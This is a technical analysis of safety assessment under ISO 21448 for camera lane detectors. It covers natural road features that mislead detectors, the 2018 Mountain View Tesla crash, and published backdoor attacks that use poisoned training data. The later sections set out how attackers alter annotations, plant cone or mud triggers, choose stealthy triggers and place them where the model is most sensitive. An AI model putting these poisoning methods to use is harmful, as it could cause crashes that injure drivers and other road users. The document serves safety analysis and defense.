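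Experts then examine the flagged scenes. They may decide that a scene was a chance occurrence or propose a new triggering condition. If they propose one, they label it in the data, add it to the network and run the test again. A drop in the number of flagged scenes supports the proposal, although the experts make the final decision. They can also test whether a condition from the original list should stay. Adee (2023) added traffic density to the network as a new condition in the thesis *Model Based System Analysis Techniques to Determine Propagation Paths of Functional Insufficiencies*. The data in this trial consisted of about 20,000 cases, mostly from European highways.

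The main advantage for finding planted triggers is that nobody has to suspect the cones in advance. If the test recordings include them and the detector fails, the network will probably not account for the failure. But experts could easily mistake one or two such failures for chance, and they would still have to notice what was special about the cones. Adee lists rare events and the availability of labelled data among the limitations of his work.

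The method also depends on correct labels in the test data. If the person who poisoned the training data also labelled the test recordings, the detector's wrong lines could match the wrong labels, and the scene would look normal. Careless labelling errors are easier to catch. Adee and colleagues illustrate errors in the ground-truth labels as one possible explanation for a flagged scene, so the search can lead experts to problems in the data as well as on the road.

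### How long an error has to last

Clause 7 also requires engineers to judge how the system responds to each condition they find. Czarnecki and Kuwajima argue that the standard lacks the concepts engineers need to do this properly for AI components, because a single error is seldom dangerous. A car that fails to detect an obstacle in one camera frame can brake harder a moment later, but it may crash if it fails to detect the obstacle in many consecutive frames.

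Their SOTIF Temporal Error and Failure Model (STEAM) therefore describes errors as sequences over time. A "hazardous error pattern" specifies which sequences are dangerous, for example by how long in total an obstacle goes undetected as the car approaches. At 20 frames a second, one wrong frame from a lane detector lasts only 50 milliseconds, and the limit on steering changes would absorb much of its effect. For lane centring, a hazardous pattern might be an estimated lane centre that is off by more than half a metre in most frames over one second. The cones could produce such a pattern because they stay in view as the car approaches.

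STEAM also classifies the conditions in a scenario by whether they affect the sensor input and whether they affect the harm. An obstacle's colour changes the camera image but not the force of a collision. Road friction affects whether the car can stop, but a camera doesn't register it. Cones beside the lane also change the image without affecting the harm, as long as the car doesn't hit them. Czarnecki and Kuwajima leave conditions that affect only the sensor input out of the hazard assessment under Clause 6 and add them under Clause 7. An analysis that follows their approach could therefore include the cones only once it reaches the search for causes.

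Their second contribution, Model-based SOTIF Analysis of Failures and Errors (MoSAFE), is a method for identifying hazardous error patterns. Engineers model the car and the road, inject deviations such as an interruption in braking, and see which ones lead to harm. They then reason backwards through the system to the "weakest precondition", the broadest set of component errors that would cause the hazardous behaviour. If the exact set is too hard to calculate, they use a larger one to be safe. From this they derive a maximum acceptable rate for each error pattern, which becomes a safety requirement for the AI component. The published case study concerns automatic speed control, so the method's value for steering remains unclear.

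Such a requirement is useful because it covers errors from any cause, whether a shadow, a careless annotator or an attacker. But it is harder to show that a detector meets it, because the measured error rate depends on which scenes the engineers test.

### From a worn line to a table entry

Engineers usually record the results of the search in a table. One entry by Expósito Jiménez and colleagues, for a small robot vehicle with lidar, concerns fog with visibility below 200 metres. The lidar may register fog particles as objects, causing the robot to brake unnecessarily. They rated the severity S1 on a scale from S0 to S3, and the exposure E2 on a scale from E1 to E4. They proposed better detection algorithms and additional sensors.

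Now suppose that the left-hand line at the bend has worn down to faint patches on pale concrete. Becker and colleagues have a general entry for this, in which the camera may not detect markings with low contrast or poor quality. They link it to two hazards, leaving the lane and failing to complete a lane change. An engineer could combine their findings with the robot team's format as follows:

| Field | Entry for the worn line |
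|---|---|
| Triggering condition | Left-hand line faint and broken, on pale concrete, in a right-hand bend |
| Functional insufficiency | The detector cannot reliably distinguish low-contrast paint from the road surface |
| Error | The detector misses the line and returns the far line of the neighbouring lane |
| Effect on the vehicle | The car drifts left out of its lane |
| Possible harm | Sideswipe or head-on collision, depending on the road |
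| Severity and controllability | Both above the lowest class, so the analysis continues |
| Exposure | To be estimated from road surveys or fleet data |
| Intended reaction | Stay in the lane, or ask the driver to take over in good time |
| Measures | Set a minimum contrast and visible share of the line that the detector must handle; below that, use road edges, kerbs or barriers; if there are none, hand over to the driver |

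The measures come from a list of 126 that Becker and colleagues compiled. Most of the numerical values in that list are still "TBD", because a required contrast ratio or handover time depends on the particular car.

Under Clause 8, engineers change the function to reduce the risk. They can restrict where it operates, improve the design or make it easier for the driver to take over. A change can also create new problems, so engineers have to repeat the search after they modify the design. For instance, they might have the system follow the vehicle ahead for a few seconds when the lane lines disappear. But that vehicle may be swerving or taking an exit, which Becker and colleagues list as a triggering event of its own. They suggest comparing its path with nearby landmarks.

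Several of the measures for the lane model depend on its confidence. Becker and colleagues give the example of a system that requires 98% confidence and starts handing over to the driver after one second below that level. A threshold like this helps when a worn line lowers the detector's confidence, but it gives much less protection when the detector returns the wrong line with high confidence, as a poisoned one might.

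### Testing, release and monitoring

Clause 9 covers the plan for verification and validation, and Clause 10 covers tests of known hazardous scenarios. For the worn line, engineers might simulate different degrees of wear, add noise to the camera images and drive over faded paint on a test track. Becker and colleagues repeat a recommendation to choose more of the difficult variations than a normal distribution would produce. They also want tests to distinguish a detector that recognises the right line from one that follows it by luck.

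Under Clause 11, engineers search for hazardous scenarios they don't yet know about. They can use random inputs, simulation, long road tests and fleet data. The experts Becker and colleagues interviewed combine these methods. For example, if a road test reveals a new type of scenario, they simulate variations of it, perhaps with another car cutting in.

It is not clear when this search should end. The 2019 specification left engineers to choose and justify how long to test, which the experts generally regarded as a gap. One approach in its annexes is to drive a target distance without meeting a new hazardous scenario, but a change to the design may mean starting again. Hoss and colleagues similarly found that the specification listed aspects of perception to test but not how to test them. The two cones might be too rare to appear in any realistic amount of driving.

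Under Clause 12, the engineers decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Becker and colleagues suggest one way to include the driver in this decision:

F ≥ P₁ × [P₂ × P₃ + (1 − P₂) × P₄]

F is the highest acceptable value, which could come from crash statistics. P₁ is the probability of meeting a triggering condition that requires the driver to take over, and P₂ is the probability that the system doesn't detect its own mistake and so gives no warning. P₃ is the probability that the driver fails to prevent harm when there is no warning, and P₄ is the same probability when there is one. The formula assumes that these probabilities are independent, which Becker and colleagues acknowledge may not be true.

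In this formula, the danger of a triggering condition depends heavily on whether the system detects its own mistakes. Suppose, for illustration, that drivers fail half the time without a warning (P₃ = 0.5) and a tenth of the time with one (P₄ = 0.1). The expression in brackets is 0.14 if the system misses 10% of its mistakes and 0.46 if it misses 90%, so the same triggering condition is more than three times as dangerous in the second case. A worn line that lowers the detector's confidence may be closer to the 10% case, and a planted trigger that leaves confidence high would be closer to the 90% case.

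If the risk is acceptable, the carmaker can release the function. Under Clause 13, its engineers continue to look for problems while customers use the cars, and they feed any new triggering condition back into the cycle. They may learn of a condition that both the analysis and the tests missed only after a customer's car has swerved.

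## Natural road features that mislead lane detectors

SOTIF analyses list features such as shadows as possible causes of wrongly detected lane lines, but they seldom report how often these features cause such errors. Zhang, Wang and colleagues measured this for 14 kinds of road feature in *LanEvil* (2024), and much the same team extended the work in *LanEvil++* (2026). Most of the features make detectors somewhat less accurate, and only a few scenes come close to making a detector fail every time.

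### How a shadow comes to look like a lane line

A painted line is a long, narrow strip that differs in brightness from the road and runs roughly in the direction of travel. A detector learns to detect such strips, whether or not they are paint. The shadow of a fence can have all these properties. Fog degrades the whole image and may hide the real line, but it doesn't create a false one.

Zhang and colleagues describe several features that can resemble lane markings. Low sun stretches the shadows of fences and streetlights across the road, while midday sun gives shadows sharper edges. Sunlight through the gaps in a railing can cast bright stripes that match lane markings in colour and shape. The shadows of overhead wires, or the lit strip between two of them, can look like a lane line. Road repairs and cracks leave linear patterns in the surface, tyres leave dark streaks, and guard rails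 run along the edge of the road. At night, wet roads reflect streetlights in white and yellow, the usual colours of lane paint.

Some of the 14 features hide a real line instead of creating a false one. Pedestrians, cars and bicycles cover the markings, and glare from low sun washes them out, especially white and dashed ones. A detector that finds no line can at least hand control back to the driver, whereas one that finds a false line will steer by it. But the first error can lead to the second, because a detector that misses the nearest line may pick the next one over.

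### Fourteen features in a simulator

Zhang and colleagues chose the features using US and British crash databases, which list shadows, dazzle and blocked views among the causes of accidents. They also considered how often each feature appears in driving datasets and how often it had made openpilot fail. They then built 94 scenes in CARLA, a driving simulator, and gave each feature five levels of severity. For every basic scene, they made a clean version and up to ten altered versions, usually changing one factor at a time. This produced 90,292 images, with 40,000 clean ones for training and 50,292 for testing. About 36,000 of the test images contain an illusion.

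The main strength of this design is that it compares the same road with and without the feature, and its weakness is that the roads are simulated. A hundred people rated the images almost as natural as real photographs (3.89 against 3.98 on a five-point scale), but a model trained on TuSimple's real motorway images had an F1 score of 96.77% on TuSimple and only 48.34% on the LanEvil++ test set. Illusions lowered the scores of the benchmark's own models by about 10 points on average, so most of that fall probably comes from the move to unfamiliar, simulated roads. The change in score when a feature is added is therefore more informative than any absolute score.

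### Shadows and reflections cost the most

Zhang and colleagues trained seven lane detectors on the clean images and tested them on the rest. On average, the illusions reduced accuracy by 5.27 percentage points and the F1 score by 10.49. The table gives the average loss across the seven models for each category. The last column comes from a smaller test on real photographs in the 2024 study.

| Category | Features | Accuracy loss, simulated | F1 loss, simulated | Accuracy loss, real photographs |
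|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road damage | Cracks, repairs, tyre marks, guard rails | 2.59 | 3.92 | 7.48 |
| Traffic obstruction | Pedestrians, vehicles, bicycles | 2.96 | 7.20 | 8.61 |
| Shadow | Streetlights, fences, rails, wires | 7.20 | 12.80 | 13.55 |
| Reflection | Sun, streetlights, vehicles | 6.95 | 13.39 | 12.84 |

Shadows reduced accuracy the most, but reflections reduced the F1 score, which counts whole lines, slightly more. The ranking also varied between models. BezierLaneNet, which fits curves, lost 9.54 points of accuracy to shadows and 5.87 to reflections, while the anchor-based LaneATT lost more to reflections than to shadows.

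GANet, a keypoint model, lost the most accuracy overall, falling from 88.08% to 80.55%. SCNN lost the least, from 69.36% to 65.31%, because it had less accuracy to lose. GANet was still far more accurate with the illusions than SCNN was without them, so SCNN's smaller loss doesn't make it the safer choice. LaneFormer, a newer model, had the highest clean accuracy (89.98%) and lost 5.29 points, between the other two.

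The severity of an illusion affects performance more than the choice of model. The mildest illusions reduced accuracy by 2.51 points on average and F1 by 6.94, while the severest reduced them by 19.07 and 33.89. The overall average accuracy loss of 5.27 is close to the mild end. If the intermediate levels lower accuracy at least as much as the mildest, the severest images make up at most about a sixth of the test set. The average therefore mostly reflects faint shadows and shallow cracks.

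In a pilot test with 100 images for each pair of categories, combining two illusions raised GANet's average performance loss only slightly, from 7.5 points with one illusion to 8.9 with two. This gives some support for testing one condition at a time, at least for natural features.

Zhang and colleagues also tested four vision-language driving models. Shadows affected these models the least and traffic obstruction the most. A feature that misleads one kind of model may therefore barely affect another, so a carmaker that replaces its detector has to repeat the measurements.

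### From wrong lines to wrong steering

A drop in lane-detection accuracy doesn't always change the car's path, so Zhang and colleagues also tested complete driving systems in the simulator. They ran eight scenes, two from each category, five times each. The car started 5 to 10 metres before the illusion, and they counted a run as a failure if the car moved more than 0.285 metres sideways within 2.5 seconds.

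Road damage caused openpilot, limited to 45 mph, to fail in 92.31% of frames. In the tyre-mark scene, the car hit a wall. LMDrive, a language-guided driving model, failed 77.5% of the time with illusions and 11.25% of the time without them. In one scene, a railing's shadow caused it to leave the road and crash.

The threshold is fairly low, since a centred car has about 0.9 metres to spare on each side, so many of the counted failures may have been deviations within the lane. The comparison with clean roads still makes the LMDrive result convincing, but the paper gives no clean-road figure for openpilot.

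In 2024, Zhang and colleagues also tested Apollo, Baidu's self-driving software, which instead stopped in six of eight tests. Stopping is safer than steering into a wall, but it is still dangerous on a motorway.

The evidence from real roads is more limited. For the photographs in the table, the researchers drove repeatedly along motorways and city streets, picked out 1,400 images with illusions and matched them with normal frames. LaneATT lost more accuracy on these than expected from the simulated results. However, the researchers selected the images by hand, and they used a version of LaneATT trained on TuSimple, which consists of motorway scenes. They also drove a real car through a shadow scene with its driver assistance switched on, and it steered noticeably off course. A confidentiality agreement prevented them from naming the car, which was not yet on sale.

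The "real-world" runs of 2026 used two small robots on a tabletop model of a road, with overhead lamps to create the shadows and textured patches to represent the damage. One robot, a JetBot, followed LaneATT's lane lines at 0.2 metres a second. It completed 32 of 40 runs without illusions and 9 of 40 with them. Every half second, its controller chose only between left, right and straight, so it had little chance to smooth out an error as a car would.

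### Training on the images that went wrong

Engineers can reduce the effect of a misleading feature once they know about it. Zhang and colleagues took images on which a detector did worse than average and looked for areas that strongly influenced its output but contained no lane line. They pasted these areas into ordinary training images and kept the correct annotations, to teach the detector to ignore such areas. They also added areas that the detector had wrongly ignored.

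This raised accuracy on the illusions by an average of 4.23 points for two detectors, LaneATT and UFLD, which had lost 5.32 and 4.44 points. Other techniques raised it by 1.24 points on average. In the 2024 tests, training on adversarial examples reduced accuracy by 1.45 points. Defenses against computed attacks evidently don't protect against shadows, so a carmaker has to test for the two separately.

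### The Mountain View crash

On 23 March 2018, a Tesla Model X was travelling south on US Highway 101 in Mountain View, California, with Autopilot on. The road ahead divided around a "gore", a long triangle of bare asphalt between the through lane and a left-hand exit. The car steered into the gore and hit the end of a concrete barrier at about 71 mph, killing the driver.

According to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* (2020), the line between the Tesla's lane and the triangular gore to its left had faded along the first half of the gore. The line on the far side of the gore was easier to see. Autopilot steered left without an alert about 5.9 seconds and 170 metres before the barrier. Two seconds later, the car was fully inside the gore. It no longer detected a vehicle ahead, so it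 accelerated towards its set speed of 75 mph.

According to GlobalSpec's *Tesla crash*, an engineering news report on the findings, the system lost the lane lines and began to follow lines to the left. About 3.5 seconds before impact, it found a "high-confidence" line on its right and then tracked both edges of the gore as if they bounded a lane. A rule that hands over to the driver when confidence is low might have helped when the lines disappeared, but it would have been much less useful a few seconds later, when the system was centring the car in the wrong place with high confidence.

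The faded line could plausibly have caused the swerve, but NTSB staff couldn't say for certain that it did, The Almanac reported, partly because the crash had destroyed the computer that might have held video. In its formal finding, the NTSB blamed limitations in the software that processed the camera images. It also concluded that the lack of diagonal stripes inside the gore probably had not mattered. Tesla said that stripes would have made no difference to the software version in the car.

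Other failures also contributed to the driver's death. He was probably playing a game on his phone, and Autopilot did not monitor his attention effectively. An earlier collision had wrecked the crash cushion in front of the barrier, and the authorities had not replaced it. The driver would most likely have survived if they had.

The driver's earlier commutes give some idea of how reliably the place misled the car. Investigators examined 15 days of data and identified two similar swerves, on 27 February and 19 March, apparently near the same gore. Both times the driver had his hands on the wheel and corrected the steering within two seconds. Tesla's service centre had updated the software between those dates, evidently without fixing the problem. On the three days before the crash, Autopilot was on for at least part of the commute, but the investigators identified no such swerve. They had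 no location data and may have missed some. Still, the same worn line seems to have misled the car on some mornings and not on others.

### Recent investigations concern poor visibility

The main US investigation now under way is about how cameras perform in poor visibility, rather than road features that resemble lane lines. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions*, dated 18 March 2026, opens an engineering analysis of Tesla's Full Self-Driving. According to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*, the analysis covers an estimated 3.2 million vehicles, and this step typically precedes a recall.

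NHTSA had linked nine crashes, one of them fatal, to a possible failure of the Tesla system that should detect when conditions such as sun glare or fog degrade the cameras and warn the driver. In several of the crashes, the software also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it, according to Just Auto's *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe*. Tesla's analysis was that a later software update might have affected three of the nine crashes. NHTSA was still asking Tesla for information in July, in its *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026).

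In another inquiry, closer to lane keeping, NHTSA began in October 2025 to evaluate about 2.88 million Teslas because cars using Full Self-Driving had run red lights and entered oncoming lanes, according to Sina's *288万辆特斯拉被调查* (2026). A car may enter an oncoming lane because it misread the markings, or because it read them correctly but planned a bad turn.

### When a weakness becomes a trigger

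A road feature is a natural trigger only if the system fails nearly every time the feature is present and seldom fails on the same road without it. An average loss of accuracy can't establish either condition. Shadows, for example, lowered accuracy by 7.20 points from a clean average of about 84%. Every image might have lost a few points, which would be a graded weakness. But the average would be the same if one image in 12 lost all its correct lane points and the others lost none, and those few scenes might each contain a trigger. The main LanEvil++ results combine the types and severities within each category, so they don't separate these possibilities.

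The driving tests are more helpful because they count failures:

| Test | Failures with illusions | Failures without |
|---|---|---|
| LMDrive, simulated | 77.5% | 11.25% |
| JetBot, all four routes | 31 of 40 | 8 of 40 |
| JetBot, its most affected route | 9 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| LIMO robot, all four routes | 36 of 40 | 17 of 40 |
| LIMO robot, its most affected route | 10 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

The LIMO robot, which used vision-language models, failed every time on one route with illusions. But it also failed four of ten runs without them, so its driving was already unreliable. The JetBot's most affected route fits the idea of a trigger better, although ten runs on a tabletop are very little evidence.

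Among the simulated road scenes, the one with tyre marks is the best candidate for a natural trigger. In 2024 Zhang and colleagues reported that openpilot made recognition errors in nearly all frames of that scene before hitting the wall. But five repeats of one simulated scene mostly show that the simulator is consistent, not whether tyre marks in general are the trigger or only these marks on this road in this light. Testing that would require putting the marks on other roads. A planted trigger, whether cones or something as ordinary as mud, should still work on other roads because the attacker trains the model to react to it in many scenes.

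On this evidence, shadows, reflections and cracks are graded weaknesses as broad classes, though a few particular scenes may contain triggers. The road feature at Mountain View is probably a graded weakness too, even though the car crashed there. This distinction doesn't affect whether they count as triggering conditions under ISO 21448, whose definition doesn't require the car to fail every time.

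A graded weakness can also be more dangerous than one that always causes a failure, if cars encounter it more often. If a car meets a misleading shadow once every 100 kilometres and swerves dangerously at one in 1,000 of them, it swerves dangerously once every 100,000 kilometres. A pattern that always causes a dangerous swerve but appears only once every 10 million kilometres causes a hundredth as many in ordinary driving. The comparison changes when someone can put the pattern on the road deliberately.

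### Which features the engineers' lists already name

Becker and colleagues' list already includes shadows, reflections, other vehicles and skid marks. It also includes faint paint and exit ramps, which together come close to describing the scene of the Mountain View crash, so an engineer with this list would have had good reason to test a faded line beside a left-hand exit.

However, the way a list describes a feature's effect on lane detection influences how engineers test for it. An engineer who reads that shadows can hide markings will probably check whether the detector still finds the paint in the shade. The LanEvil scenes require a different test, in which the paint is fully visible and a railing casts a second, brighter line beside it.

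## Triggers planted through poisoned training data

Someone who poisons a lane detector's training data chooses both the trigger and the error it causes, whereas a natural trigger is a by-product of training that engineers have to discover. Three studies have planted triggers in lane detectors this way, using traffic cones in 2022, mud in 2024, and computer-generated mud and cones in 2025. They give strong evidence that a small number of altered images can plant a trigger. How well such triggers work on a real road is much less certain, partly because the usual measure of success is hard to interpret.

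### How altered images teach the mistake

The attacker poisons an image by inserting the trigger into an ordinary road photograph and changing the annotation, for instance by bending a lane boundary to the left. Han and colleagues write the resulting training set as (S₀ \ S) ∪ Sᵗ, where S₀ is the original set, S is the small group of images the attacker removes, and Sᵗ contains the altered versions that replace them.

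The developers then train the model as usual, but the total error that training minimises now has two parts:

total error = error on clean images + error on poisoned images

Tracing the painted lines reduces the first part but not the second, because the poisoned annotations contradict the paint. A model can reduce both by learning to trace the paint except when the trigger is present. The trigger is a reliable cue for this exception because it appears in every poisoned image and almost no clean ones. The training procedure does not distinguish this exception from a useful one, such as following temporary yellow lines at roadworks.

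The clean images far outnumber the poisoned ones, so the model still learns to handle ordinary roads. The model probably also learns a trigger more easily if the trigger object is rare in clean images. If many clean images showed the object with correct annotations, the model would learn to ignore it, and the attacker would need more poisoned images to counteract this.

### Four kinds of error

The attacker can choose the error by choosing how to alter the annotation. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Physical-world Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection*, defined four kinds. (This is a separate study from LanEvil, which also has a Zhang as its first author.)

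| Error | Change to the annotation | Likely effect on lane centring |
|---|---|---|
| Disappearance | Delete every lane boundary | The system has nothing to follow and hands over or stops |
| Straightening | Continue the straight first part of each boundary and discard the bend | The car drives straight on at the bend |
| Rotation | Turn each boundary around its starting point by a fixed angle | The car heads for the next lane or the roadside |
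| Offset | Move every point sideways by a fixed number of pixels | The car drives off-centre |

For a safety analyst, disappearance differs from the other three because the car can detect it and hand control to the driver. Straightened, rotated and shifted lines still look like a plausible lane, so they would pass a check that only tests whether the detector found two lines.

The attacker also chooses the size of the error. In their main tests, Zhang and colleagues rotated the lines by 4.5 degrees and shifted them by 60 pixels in images 1,280 pixels wide.

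### One upright cone and one fallen cone

In 2022, Han and colleagues published the first backdoor attack on lane detection. Their trigger is the pair of cones from the bend. Its shape and position are fixed, so two cones arranged differently or placed elsewhere are not supposed to activate the backdoor.

The researchers poisoned between 20 and 100 of the 3,626 training images in the TuSimple dataset and trained four lane-detection models, one from each main family. In each poisoned image, they bent one lane boundary in the wrong direction and left the others correct. They then tested each model on 50 clean images and on the same 50 images with the trigger cones added.

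To measure the effect, they compared the direction in which the car should travel with the direction implied by the detected lines. If P_s is the car's position, P_g the correct destination and P_t the predicted one, the error is the angle between the two directions:

α = arccos [ (P_sP_g · P_sP_t) / (|P_sP_g| |P_sP_t|) ]

Each destination is the midpoint between the far ends of the two lane boundaries. The table gives the average error in degrees for the poisoned models.

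| Model | No cones | Cones, 20 poisoned images | Cones, 100 poisoned images |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCNN | 0.8 | 22.3 | 24.6 |
| LaneATT | 0.6 | 24.6 | 25.4 |
| UltraFast | 0.5 | 15.8 | 20.8 |
| PolyLaneNet | 2.7 | 23.4 | 24.6 |

Averaged over all poisoning levels, the error with the cones ranged from 18.5 degrees for UltraFast to 25.7 degrees for LaneATT. Unpoisoned models that saw the same cones had an average error of at most 3.1 degrees. This comparison is the best evidence in the study because it shows that the cones alone don't confuse a lane detector and that the poisoning alone does no visible harm.

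Poisoning 20 images was nearly as effective as poisoning 100, except for UltraFast. That is 0.55% of the training set, and an annotator could alter that many in an afternoon. The angles are less informative about how far a car would swerve, because they are based on points in the camera image. An error of 23 degrees there doesn't mean that the car would steer 23 degrees off course.

Han and colleagues also tested their attacks with real cones, using a Baidu Apollo vehicle and a small unmanned vehicle. The small vehicle mistook a right-hand bend for a left-hand one, turned left and hit roadside trees. For comparison, videos on their project page show an unpoisoned model at the same two sites. Han and colleagues don't report how many runs succeeded or failed, so these tests show that the attack can work outdoors but not how often it does.

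### Mud of any shape

A fixed trigger position is a drawback for the attacker because a camera on a moving car sees the cones from a different distance and angle in every frame. When Zhang and colleagues reproduced the cone attack with a sideways shift as the error, it worked well on test images that resembled the poisoned ones. With LaneATT, 94% of the lane points in these images landed where the attacker wanted them, but this fell to 55% when the researchers moved the cones and to 51% in simulated bright sunlight.

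The BadLANE attack uses mud as its trigger. Its designers collected pictures of mud and extracted the shades of brown. In each poisoned image, they scattered 900 brown pixels within a square of 100 by 100 pixels, varying the shape and position at random. Because the shape and position keep changing, the model learns to react to a sufficient amount of the right brown. They also trained a second network to generate triggers with traces of rain, snow, shadow or sunlight, so that the backdoor would still work when these conditions changed the mud's appearance.

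With 10% of the images poisoned, an average of 83% to 95% of the points, depending on the model, landed where the attacker wanted them across changes in viewpoint, size and weather. With 1% poisoned (about 36 images), the averages ranged from 67% to 88%. Pictures of mud that the models had never seen in training also activated the backdoor.

For a physical test, Zhang and colleagues put a poisoned LaneATT on a JetBot robot and drove it at 1 km/h along a straight stretch of model road indoors. They placed A4-sized mud stickers on the road or dirtied up to 10% of the camera lens. They ran every combination 20 times and counted how often the robot left its lane:

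| Conditions | Clean road and lens | Mud on the road | Dirt on the lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level camera, normal light | 5% | 95% | 85% |
| Camera tilted down 30° | 5% | 90% | 85% |
| Level camera, bright light | 10% | 90% | 75% |

The differences are far too large to be due to chance. However, all 180 runs used the poisoned model, so the test can't show how much of the failure comes from the poisoning. Mud might also mislead a robot running a clean model, as shadows and imitation road damage did in the LanEvil++ tests. A few runs of a clean model over the same stickers would have settled this, as the clean models did in the cone study.

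### Where the model is most sensitive

Both of these attacks place the trigger without regard to which parts of the image influence the model most. *Towards Stealthy and Effective Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection* (Liao, Cao and colleagues, 2025), presented at the computer-vision conference CVPR in 2026, introduces an attack called DBALD that is meant to improve on this. Several of the researchers work at or with the carmaker Changan.

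They first calculate how sensitive the model's error L is to each pixel of an image x:

M(i, j) = Σₖ |∂L / ∂x(i, j, k)|

Here i and j give the pixel's position, and k runs over its colour channels. A high value means that a small change to that pixel would change the error considerably. L depends on the attack. To make lanes disappear, they use the part of the training error that concerns whether a lane exists. To shift or rotate lanes, they use the part that concerns where the lines are. They then slide a window over the road surface and choose the most sensitive of 100 to 400 candidate places. An image generator adds a patch of mud or a small cone there, given an instruction such as "Add a small traffic cone".

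DBALD's average score was between 81% and 95% on TuSimple, depending on the model, and between 67% and 76% on CULane, a dataset with crowded city streets. When Liao and colleagues placed the mud at random, the CULane scores fell by between 0.7 and 7.5 percentage points, so careful placement accounted for only part of the scores.

Liao and colleagues then tested a poisoned LaneATT outside the datasets, on 100 photographs of real cones taken on four closed roads by day and by night. The attack success rate was 57%, and on 50 photographs of real mud it was 62%. They regard the cone result as a real threat and say the rate was lower than in simulation because they had not retrained the model on images from those roads.

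### What the success rate measures

It would be natural to read 57% as 57 successful attacks out of 100, but the score counts lane points. For shifted and rotated lanes, both BadLANE and DBALD use the formula

attack success rate = Σ Cᵢ* / Σ Sᵢ*

where Sᵢ* is the number of lane points in the attacker's altered annotation for image i, and Cᵢ* is the number of those that the model places within 20 pixels. This is the usual TuSimple accuracy score with the attacker's lines in place of the true ones.

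Zhang and colleagues also tested two simpler triggers, a white square in the corner of the image and a faint picture blended over it. With PolyLaneNet, both scored between 52.6% and 53.1% however the trigger was varied, which suggests that the model never reacted to it. Failed attacks on the other models also cluster just above 50%. A model that ignores the trigger should score close to zero when the attacker wants a shift of 60 pixels, since its points would be 60 pixels from the target. It is unclear why the failed attacks score higher, but the scoring program may give credit for image rows in which neither the model nor the altered annotation has a lane point.

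So on TuSimple, the scale for a shift attack seems to start at about 53%, not at zero. It ends a little above 90%, because even a perfectly obedient model misplaces some points. A rough conversion gives the share of points that really follow the trigger:

share = (score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

If the floor is 53% and the ceiling 92%, a score of 57% means about 10% of the points followed the trigger. The same correction lowers the reproduced cone attack's average across conditions from about 70% to roughly 44%. BadLANE's scores are mostly close to the ceiling, so its success on test images still holds after the correction.

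The floor may be lower on CULane. The score there fell to 32% when Liao and colleagues shrank their mud trigger to 10 by 10 pixels, so the floor is unlikely to be much higher than 32%. With a floor of 32% and a ceiling of 74%, the same 57% would mean that about 60% of the points followed the trigger. Liao and colleagues don't state which dataset the road-test model was trained on. The photographs also came from roads unlike those in either dataset, which could change both the floor and the ceiling.

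The 57% could therefore come from a trigger that barely works or from one that works more often than not. Photographs of the same roads without cones would have shown directly what score to expect when the attack fails, but the study reports no such control. When Liao and colleagues added artificial rain, blur and obstructions to the photographs, the scores fell to between 45% and 49%. They take this as a sign of robustness, but on the TuSimple scale those scores would be lower than a failed attack's.

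The score is even less useful for straightening. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, the simple triggers and the cones scored between 86% and 95%, about the same as BadLANE, and with PolyLaneNet the cones did slightly better than BadLANE. Most lane points lie on the straight part of the road, so a model that ignores the trigger still agrees with most of the altered annotation. Disappearance is much easier to judge because a failed attack can score far lower than a successful one. BadLANE scored between 91% and 97%, while one of the simple triggers scored only 5% with PolyLaneNet.

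Han and colleagues had already warned against success rates of this kind. They calculated a different one, which counts an image as a success if accuracy falls by more than a chosen threshold, and it was very low even for attacks that visibly worked. Accuracy is measured over every lane in the image, but their attack changes only the car's own lane, so a poisoned SCNN still had an accuracy of about 70% on images with the trigger. They concluded that accuracy can't reflect the attack's real effect and used the angle instead, although they still cite a success rate of about 96% in their introduction.

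Zhang and colleagues rejected the angle because a larger error isn't necessarily the one the attacker planned. That objection is fair when comparing attacks, but a SOTIF analyst is assessing danger, and a swerve is equally dangerous whether or not an attacker planned it. The most useful result would be the car's sideways movement with and without the trigger, for a poisoned and an unpoisoned model. None of the three studies reports this for a full-sized car.

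### Ordinary to look at but rare

Planted triggers in general should look ordinary but almost never occur by chance, which is the rule Han and colleagues followed with their cones. A single upright cone would turn up too often by chance, and a bright purple pyramid would look out of place. Their compromise was a pair of cones, which are ordinary objects in a rare arrangement.

Liao and colleagues apply a version of the same rule with a numerical threshold. They accept a new trigger only if it differs by more than 0.15 from similar harmless objects in the clean images on LPIPS, a measure of how different two images look to a person. They found cone-like shapes in only 129 of these images and mud-like textures in none. They report a false-positive rate of 8.2% on clean data and accept that some accidental activations are inevitable.

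Mud is common on real roads, even if it is missing from the dataset. Tractors leave it on country roads, lorries carry it out of building sites and rain splashes it onto lenses. BadLANE is designed to react to mud of almost any shape, including dirt on the camera. This makes the trigger reliable for the attacker but also likely to go off by accident, so a car with this backdoor could soon start to swerve in wet weather without any attacker nearby.

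A trigger that is rare in the data is easy to teach and doesn't lower the model's accuracy on standard test images, but it is likely to stay hidden once people drive the car only if it is also rare on the road. Mud is rare in the data but not on the road. The pair of cones is probably rare in both, though Han and colleagues checked only datasets.

The mud backdoor is the greater danger in everyday driving because cars would meet its trigger often, which also makes ordinary test drives more likely to expose it. The cones would cause very few accidental crashes and would mainly be useful to someone who sets them out on purpose. A competent attacker would prefer the cones or something like them. The triggers that matter most for security therefore add the least to the ordinary accident risk that SOTIF engineers estimate.

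A trigger this rare is also harder for the attacker to recreate on the road, because the cones must be arranged exactly. The results for moved cones suggest that small placement errors could defeat the attack. Han and colleagues expect their backdoor to activate when the car is at a certain distance from the cones. If that range is short, a fast car may pass through it in a few frames, and the limit on steering changes would keep much of the error from reaching the wheels.

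### Who could poison the data

The three studies assume different kinds of access:

| Attack | What the attacker can reach | What the attacker knows about the model | Share of images poisoned in the main tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cones | A small part of the training data | Nothing | 0.55% to 2.8% |
| BadLANE | The original training set | The type of model, to generate the weather-proof triggers | 10% |
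| DBALD | The original training set | Which model the victim will use | 10% |

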